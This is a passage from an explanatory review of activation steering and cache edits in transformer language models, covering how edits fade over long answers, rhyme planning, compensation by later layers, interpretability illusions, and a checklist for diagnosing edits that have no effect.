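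The same dilution happens as the answer grows. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured it by following two different prompts with the same human-written text and comparing the hidden states along that text. Any difference had to come from the prompts through attention, because the later words were identical. It shrank roughly as a power of the number of tokens t since the prompt:

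difference ∝ t^(−α)

Beyond the first few layers, the decay exponent α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models. With α = 0.6, the difference at the 1,024th token is about one-twelfth of its size at the 16th. In untrained models with the same architecture, α was about 0.2 to 0.5, so training made the prompt's effect fade faster. Xiang's explanation is that later tokens pick up information from the prompt and pass it on, and training suppresses much of this relay.

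Xiang also proved an upper limit on the difference for transformers whose attention scores stay within fixed bounds. For a prompt of P tokens and a model of L layers, it is proportional to

P (log t)^(L−1) / t

The 1/t comes from the prompt's shrinking share of attention, and the logarithms come from relay through later tokens. The limit is far too loose to predict anything at the lengths Xiang measured in trained models, so the values of α come only from measurement.

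These experiments changed the wording of a prompt, not a hidden state, so an edit could fade at a different rate. A strong edit also starts from a larger difference. When Xiang raised the attention scores of the prompt tokens to offset their shrinking share of attention, the trace stopped fading or grew. A milder increase made models follow instructions more closely, but they also began to repeat the instructions in their answers.

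### Editing the last token's cache entry

The cache edit by Belitsky and colleagues, described earlier, uses the last prompt token differently. The model predicts the first word of the answer from an extra neutral token, so the edit can affect even that word only through attention.

They aimed to make small models reason step by step without being asked. Their vectors are also average differences, which supports Zhu and Zhu's view that an experimenter doesn't need to train a vector for a single position.

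The table averages the published accuracy scores of six models with 0.36 to 8 billion parameters. The first three columns of results use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token. The last two count the models that scored higher with the cache edit than with no edit.

| Benchmark | No edit | "Let's think step by step" | Cache edit | Improved, greedy | Improved, sampling |
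|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 59.9 | 61.1 | 62.6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 49.1 | 50.9 | 49.1 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 55.8 | 56.3 | 56.8 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 65.9 | 68.2 | 67.5 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The gains are small and uneven. Arithmetic, where step-by-step reasoning should help most, did not improve on average, and with sampling, five of the six models did slightly worse. In a separate test on harder maths problems, Llama-3.1-70B improved from 66.2% to 73.6%.

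The edit had a much clearer effect on how the models wrote. Average answer length rose from 74–160 tokens to 225–329, longer than with the step-by-step request. Belitsky and colleagues also built vectors for five styles of reasoning and tested each on 20 questions with a 360-million-parameter model. The answers matched the intended style 95% of the time for numbered steps and for chains of "if" and "then", 90% for analogies, and only 35% and 15% for two less common styles.

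In one model where the two strengths were varied separately, accuracy was highest with 0.3 times the average key difference and 6 times the average value difference. The best strength for keys was therefore a twentieth of the best strength for values, as one might expect if errors in keys do more harm.

### Rhymes planned at a line break

In a rhyming couplet, the first line constrains the last word of the second, many tokens later. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Its features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. A feature here is a pattern of activity that a separately trained network has linked to a recognizable concept.

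When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the second line ended in "habit" instead. When they added a "green" feature, the model wrote a line that led up to "green". The line break was the last token of the prompt, so an edit there changed the word at the end of the second line.

Open models don't all use the line break this way. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports experiments that added vectors to change a couplet's rhyme, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break. In Gemma-3-27B, editing the word changed the rhyme in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30. Over the next ten layers, editing the line break produced the new rhyme in 85–95% of cases. The rhyme information had apparently moved from the word to the line break.

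In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, editing the last word worked at every layer tested, while editing the line break did no better than chance. Later tokens in these models seem to get the rhyme from the word. The final prompt token is therefore not always the best place for an edit meant to last, even though every later token can attend to it. Qwen and Llama merge the comma and line break into one token, while Gemma keeps them separate, which might partly explain why the models differ.

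Editing the rhyme may also change the words before it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) measures how many tokens each steered line shares with the original before the two diverge. Steering the rhyme changed the line more than ordinary random sampling did in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion. The larger models seem to adjust the middle of the line to suit the new ending.

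By the time a larger model reaches the last word, much of the edit's effect may therefore come through the text already written. In *What's the plan?* (2026), researchers checked this by taking lines written under steering, having the model write the last word again, and counting how often it belonged to the new rhyme family. If the model gives the new rhyme without the edit, the words in between were enough to produce it.

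### A lasting state or a changed opening

Zhu and Zhu offer two explanations for why the effects of their short edits last. The edit may set up an internal state that keeps guiding the answer, or it may change the first few words, which then guide the rest. They say their experiments don't distinguish between the two.

A changed opening may be enough to sustain a refusal after the edit. In one example, the edited model began with "Sorry" and went on to refuse a request for instructions on making a drug. An unedited model that had already written "Sorry" would probably refuse too. An experimenter could test this by starting an unedited model's answers with "Sorry" and counting refusals. Some of the style changes that Belitsky and colleagues produced might work the same way, since all the answers that reasoned by analogy began with "Just like".

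An edit after the last layer would be another useful control, because it can change the first word but nothing in the cache. If it produced the same first word and the same later behaviour as a middle-layer edit, the cached change would be unnecessary for that behaviour.

The opening words of a maths solution rarely determine how its last line will look, so they are a weaker explanation for the format of the final answer. But the edit might also make the model write its working in plain text, and the last line might continue in that style. Reprocessing the working without the edit would show whether the text alone is enough to produce that format.

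*VERS* (2026) reports a large test of this kind on edits at the paragraph breaks in a reasoning model's answers. The researchers ran the same 789 finished answers, totaling 1.93 million tokens, through the model twice, once with the edits and once without. About 1% of the tokens came directly after an edited break, and the edits changed their probabilities by a median factor of 793. The probabilities of the other tokens, which the edits could reach only through the cache, changed very little.

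So these edits worked mainly by changing how a paragraph began, which is strong evidence for the text route but doesn't rule out a cached effect at a few important tokens. Most words in a solution follow from the words just before them, whatever the cache holds. An edit could therefore decide whether the last line has a box and still leave almost all of the other 2,400 tokens in an average answer unchanged. The margin at that one choice would measure a cached effect better than the change at a typical token.

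An edit can affect a single later choice through the cache. Huang and Liu found this effect after editing a single position, but only one token later. Berg and Kaiser found it after much more text, but they had steered hundreds of positions. Neither result shows that a single cached position can still guide a choice hundreds of tokens later if the text is unchanged, and the fading that Xiang measured makes this harder as the answer grows. On this evidence, the lasting refusals come more from the changed opening than from a lasting state, while the cause of the lasting format is still unclear.

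### When later edits are still needed

If an edit's effect lasts because of the words it produced, it should last only while those words make the model likely to continue in the same way. A refusal tends to do this, because each sentence of it makes a switch to compliance less likely, but a story meant to sound fearful can easily drift back to a neutral tone.

In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) studied which generated tokens to steer when only a fixed share can be steered. They kept the vector, strength and layer the same and changed only the choice of tokens. They steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to write less toxic text, or text that expressed fear or sadness.

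Their simpler method steers the tokens whose hidden states are furthest from the desired direction. The other also takes recent tokens into account. It steers token t with probability

p_t = p_0 + κ_p e_t + κ_i ē_t

kept between 0 and 1. Here e_t is how far the current state falls short of a target, ē_t is a running average of recent shortfalls, and κ_p and κ_i set how strongly the method reacts to each. The constant p_0 keeps the total number of edits within the limit. A long drift away from the target therefore brings more edits than a brief dip.

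With the fewest edits, both methods changed behaviour two to three times as much as steering randomly chosen tokens. For the two emotions, steering about half of the tokens with the second method had 89–92% of the effect of steering every token. So during generation, an edit has more effect where the model has drifted from the target.

In their mathematical analysis, Eshraghi and colleagues assume that each state keeps a fraction φ of the previous state's alignment with the target. The contribution of a single edit is then multiplied by φ at every token. With φ = 0.9, it would fall to 35% after ten tokens and 0.5% after fifty, so an edit at the start could not control a long text by itself.

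That is an assumption about internal alignment, not a measurement of how long behaviour lasts, and a fixed φ leaves out any lasting influence of the words themselves. The study also had no condition in which steering stopped after the first token, so it doesn't contradict Zhu and Zhu. The two studies also used different kinds of model and task. Eshraghi and colleagues used base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, and measured qualities that must be present throughout the continuation.

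Later edits can also help when the prompt conflicts with the first edit. Bao and colleagues added requests to their prompts to leave out the concept they were steering towards. Steering every token at full strength was the most effective against these requests, but it also damaged the models' general abilities the most.

Steering every token causes a further problem in long conversations. *Improving Activation Steering* (2026) describes how the edited states build up in the cache, where the model keeps reusing them, until its replies lose coherence over several turns. The cached effect was very small in *VERS*, but it can evidently become large when every generated token is edited. The VERS edits covered only about 3–5% of tokens, and their effect did not fade over the answer because each new paragraph break brought a new edit.

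When fewer tokens are edited, each edit usually needs to be stronger. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) tests steering at randomly chosen tokens. Steering a fraction of the tokens produced most of the effect of steering all of them, but the best strength rose as that fraction fell. Zhu and Zhu's attention formula gives the same trade-off for a single position.

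## Edits that later tokens can see but do not use

An edit can reach later tokens in time, with no stale states interfering, and still leave the answer unchanged. Suppose an experimenter edits the hidden state at the Colosseum's name during prefill, below the layers that look up the city. Later heads attend to the new key and value, but the model still writes "Rome". Other positions may still hold the old fact, or later layers may offset the change. The edit may also have moved the state in a direction that a probe can read but that does not affect the answer.

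### Copies at other positions

Prompts often hold the same information in several places. The text may mention a city such as Rome more than once, and attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Feng and Steinhardt, for example, had to edit both a name and the token after it to change which country the model associated with that name.

Suppose an attention head gives a weight of 0.2 to each of four positions that hold the fact "Rome", and the remaining 0.2 to positions that hold nothing about the city. Each copy of "Rome" has a value of −1, and editing a copy to "Paris" changes its value to +1. If the weights stay the same and each unit of output adds 5 nats of margin, the results are as follows:

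| Copies edited | Head output | Margin of Paris over Rome (nats) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 | −4 | Rome |
| 1 | −0.4 | −2 | Rome |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| 3 | +0.4 | +2 | Paris |
| 4 | +0.8 | +4 | Paris |

The first edit moves the attention output a quarter of the way toward the other answer, so the model's answer stays the same. To reach a tie by editing one position, the experimenter would have to double the value change, or keep it the same and also change the position's key so that its attention weight triples relative to the others.

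Removing a copy changes the output even less than rewriting it. If the experimenter blocks attention to one of the four copies, the softmax redistributes that copy's weight among the remaining positions. The three remaining copies get 0.25 each, and the output only moves from −0.8 to −0.75.

This failure shows up when edits have small effects individually but a large effect together. The effects don't have to add up as neatly as they do here. If a later MLP responds fully to even one remaining mention of Rome, the first three edits have no effect and the fourth switches the answer. Testing one position at a time therefore can't rule out copies.

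*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) shows how quickly information can spread beyond the position where it started. The researchers corrupted some tokens in a prompt, then patched in states from a clean run. In the earliest layers, patching the corrupted positions had the most effect. By layers 3 to 4 of their controlled model, patching those positions did almost nothing, and patching the other positions had most of the effect. Pretrained models showed the same shift on all three tasks. In the controlled model, switching off all eight heads in one layer left accuracy close to normal on average, but some layers could matter more than the average suggests.

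### Compensation by later layers

Once attention has carried an edit to a later token, later layers may offset its effect. To measure this, researchers compare a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the answer's logit while everything else stays fixed, and the total effect also includes the responses of later layers. If removing a component lowers the logit by less than its direct effect, later layers have offset part of the loss.

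McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured both the total and direct effects in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output at the final token with its output on other prompts. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. They call this kind of compensation the Hydra effect.

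Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also responded by lowering it less when an attention layer that promoted this answer was missing. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and removing a head sometimes raised the logit.

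Some of this repair comes from normalization. Removing a head's output often shortens the final hidden state, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the state counts for more. If S and S' are the divisors before and after, then

change in logit = (S/S' − 1) × old logit + (S/S') × change in direct effect

With an old logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a direct loss of 0.5, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no later head or MLP has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that normalization accounts for up to 30% of self-repair.

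They also traced part of the repair to neurons that partly erase what earlier components write. If an early component adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds with −0.7x, removing the component also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Likewise, if an edit added 1 nat to the "Paris" logit, the neuron's response would reduce the net gain to 0.3 nats.

Compensation, like copying, can make separate changes look harmless. In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads copy the right name in sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three changes the right name's margin over the other name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

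An experimenter can tell compensation from copies by comparing the other components' outputs with and without the edit, since only a compensating component changes its output. Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads but held the backups at their normal outputs, and the margin fell sharply. The backups also seem to respond specifically to the loss of these heads. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, their method no longer picked out the same backups.

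Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that a backup switches on. They argue that the compensating components were already opposing the signal, and that removing the signal simply removes the opposition. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They set these neurons to a series of levels λ, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value for the opposite verdict and 0 is halfway between. The contribution of a later component r was close to a straight line:

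E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

A negative slope γ_r means the component opposes the signal in proportion to its strength. Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at λ = ±0.5 with a median error of 9% of each component's range, which is good evidence that these components do not switch suddenly. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights linked them to words for truth or falsity, so opposition may be less common in other components.

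If later layers compensate in proportion to the edit, a stronger edit should help. When they cancel 70% of a change, moving the margin by 1 nat takes a push of about 3.3 nats. The compensation is linear only between the two natural values. Beyond λ = −1 it levels off, so a very strong edit may overcome it.

A correction can also begin in the next layer, at the edited position itself. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the hidden state. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed the previous one's addition, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they doubled a layer's addition, the next layer opposed it more strongly.

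The correction depends on an edit's direction, so two edits of equal size could differ greatly in size after one layer. If a layer responds to a small change Δ by adding μΔ, the amount left is (1 + μ)Δ. Among the strongest directions in what a layer adds, many had μ near −1, so the next layer removed them almost completely. Others had μ near 0.5 and grew by half. Even when the next layer removes an edit, later tokens can use it once, through that layer's attention, because the layer computes the position's key and value before it makes the correction.

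In Llama 3.1 8B, these corrections were more frequent at line breaks (12.4 per token) than at a word like "sustainability" (7.6). This could matter for edits at the final prompt token, which is often a line break, but Patrawala and colleagues did not compare edits at the two kinds of token. None of these experiments edited a cached state. They show how later layers can shrink a change after attention has delivered it, but not how often this happens to single-position edits.

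### Directions that a probe can read but the model does not use

A linear probe can use any direction that separates its training examples, whether or not later layers use it. Suppose a hidden state holds two numbers, (−5, −1) for Rome and (5, 1) for Paris, and the model's answer depends only on the second. A probe that uses only the first number classifies every unedited state correctly. If we edit (−5, −1) to (5, −1), the probe outputs "Paris" but the model still answers "Rome".

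In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) found such directions in GPT-2 Small. They studied the sentences about Mary and John, where the model keeps track of which name came first. They looked at a direction in layer 8's MLP activations that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. This direction separated the two name orders better than the part of the activations that the matrix does use. Editing it had no effect, which follows from the matrix mapping it to zero.

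In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) cite a study of GPT-2 XL in which activations closely tracked a concept but had little or no effect on predictions that depended on that concept. Similarly, Berg and Kaiser's base model had the pleasantness direction but made little use of it.

A readable direction may even steer the model towards the opposite of the intended behaviour. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found this with ordinary difference vectors on three of the four tasks it tested, where the vector had the wrong sign at most layers. A neuron's weights can also be a poor guide to its effect. Among Ahmad and colleagues' components, some of the neurons that promoted words for truth or falsity had no effect on the verdict, and others opposed it.

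When later tokens don't use the edited direction, the probe's score typically changes as intended but the margin doesn't. Replacing the whole state at the same position and layer with one from a prompt about the Louvre is a useful comparison. If this changes the margin and the probe edit doesn't, the position matters and the problem is the chosen direction.

### When an edit works through a dormant pathway

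The opposite mistake is to conclude from a successful edit that the model normally uses the edited direction. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, and a three-number network shows how it can arise. Given an input x, the network computes the hidden numbers (x, 0, x) and then the output

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The first number varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

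For x = 1, the hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1). An experimenter patches them from a run with x = 5, along a direction that combines the first two numbers equally. The patch adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patched direction appears to carry x, although the third number, which normally carries it, is still 1. The disconnected first number differed between the runs, and the patch used this difference to activate the dormant second number.

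In GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues trained directions to switch the order of the two names, then patched them at the last token in layer 8. The next table shows how much of the original margin each patch removed, where 100% is a tie, and how often the answer switched. The disconnected part is what the output matrix maps to zero for the MLP, and what the three name-copying heads cannot use in their queries for the residual stream.

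| Patched | Margin removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part alone | 0% | 0.0% |
| Trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part alone | 13.9% | 0.4% |

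The MLP direction had a large effect even though patching all of the MLP's activations slightly strengthened the original answer. Most of the direction's effect depended on its disconnected part, which can't influence anything by itself. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect without its disconnected part.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. At the last token of a subject's name, they trained an MLP direction that replaced one remembered fact with another, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part. They also proved that for every such patch, a small weight change gives the same MLP output at that token. This could explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing found little, since an edit can create a route to the new answer in a layer that never stored the old one.

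Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that the patches reveal real facts about how networks distribute information, and that natural differences between inputs can lie partly along directions that the next matrix ignores. In the toy network, they apply the test to the direction of the third number, which is plainly the right one. When they keep only the part of that direction that the output uses, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects a correct explanation.

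That result depends on the vector's length. Wu and colleagues use the remaining part at its shortened length. Rescaled to length 1, it gives an output of 5, the full effect. But the misleading direction also passes the test after rescaling, because its remaining part points the same way. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that removing half of a margin can mean very little, such as when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Here, though, the margin averaged about 3.3 nats, so removing 46.7% of it shifts it by roughly 1.5 nats. For the factual edits, they object that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and would probably not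 work on others. That is a good reason not to treat such a direction as the model's general way of storing locations, but it doesn't explain why the effect needs a disconnected part.

Makelov and colleagues recommend editing the residual stream, where no skip connection can carry the old information past the edit at that position. Most of the hidden-state edits described so far already do this. Makelov and colleagues also recommend checking more than the final answer, since a successful edit shows what the model can be made to do but may be weak evidence of what it normally does.

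### What attention maps leave out

An attention map shows how much weight each token gives to earlier positions. It doesn't show the values at those positions, so an edit that changes only a value leaves that layer's map unchanged. A map can also change with no effect on the answer, for instance if attention moves from one copy of a fact to another.

In an example from robotics, *STAR* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) edits the late hidden states of models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. It replaces each late layer's update with a running average of recent updates so that information about the target object lasts longer.

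To test whether the hidden states depended on the object, Zhao and colleagues hid its pixels and measured the relative change in the states. In the model π0.5, the edit raised this change from 0.056 to 0.087 at layer 18. Hiding equally large areas elsewhere had a smaller effect. With the edit, the average success rate on one set of simulated tasks rose from 48.2% to 50.1%. Yet the attention maps looked much the same, and the share of attention on the object barely changed.

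The small gain in success came mostly from one group of tasks, where success rose from 6.8% to 18.8%, while it fell slightly in three of the other four groups. The method also edits several late layers at once, so it provides little evidence about how often single-position edits leave attention unchanged. But it does show that similar attention maps are poor evidence that an edit had no effect. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha's steering experiment in language models also supports this, since steering kept most of its effect when they froze the attention scores.

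An attention map is still useful for finding positions that receive almost no weight. To learn whether an edit matters, an experimenter has to measure the head's output and the margin.

### Working out why an edit did nothing

When an edit leaves the answer unchanged, the following checks narrow down the cause. They assume the experimenter has ruled out stale states and made the edit below the layers that need it.

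| Check | If not | If so |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the keys and values at the edited position change? | The cache route is closed. Look for a coding error, a rebuilt cache or an edit too high in the model. | Rules out an edit that never reached the cache. |
| 2. Does any later head attend to the position? | The new value can't have much effect. Rules out compensation as the main cause. | Rules out a position that later tokens ignore. |
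| 3. Does the output of those heads change? | The heads can't use this change, or its effects through the key and value cancel. Rules out later layers as the cause. | Rules out an edit that is invisible to attention. |
| 4. Does the margin move more when later layers keep their unedited outputs? | Rules out compensation by those layers. | Later layers were cancelling the edit. |
| 5. Does editing all the copies move the margin much more? | Rules out copies at the positions tested. | Other copies were holding the old answer in place. |
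| 6. Did the original edit move the margin towards the new answer? | The direction is probably unused, or has the wrong sign. | The edit works, but the answer was too far from switching. |

The first three checks should cover the answer and the tokens between the edit and the answer, because one of those tokens may pass the edit on. Heads also need to be tested together. Wu and colleagues trained directions to switch the name order through layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Editing any single head switched no answers, while editing the whole attention block's output switched about 48%.

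In check 4, the experimenter should also hold the final normalization fixed, since it can offset a change even when no head or MLP responds. If the margin moves less with the later layers held fixed, those layers were amplifying the edit, as the late MLPs did for one of Huang and Liu's heads.

Check 5 is difficult when nobody knows where the copies are. One solution is to start with an edit that must work. If two prompts of equal length differ only in the landmark, replacing one prompt's hidden states with the other's at every position in the output of one layer reproduces the other prompt's first answer token exactly. The experimenter can then restore the original states in groups and see when the answer switches back. If states from the other prompt at a few positions are enough to produce "Paris" but a probe edit at the same positions isn't, the probe's direction is the likely problem.

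The last check requires the margin's starting value as well as its change. If "Rome" leads by 6 nats and the edit reduces the lead to 5.6, none of the earlier failures has completely blocked the edit. Reaching a tie would take an effect 15 times as large, and normalization may limit the effect of a stronger edit long before then.
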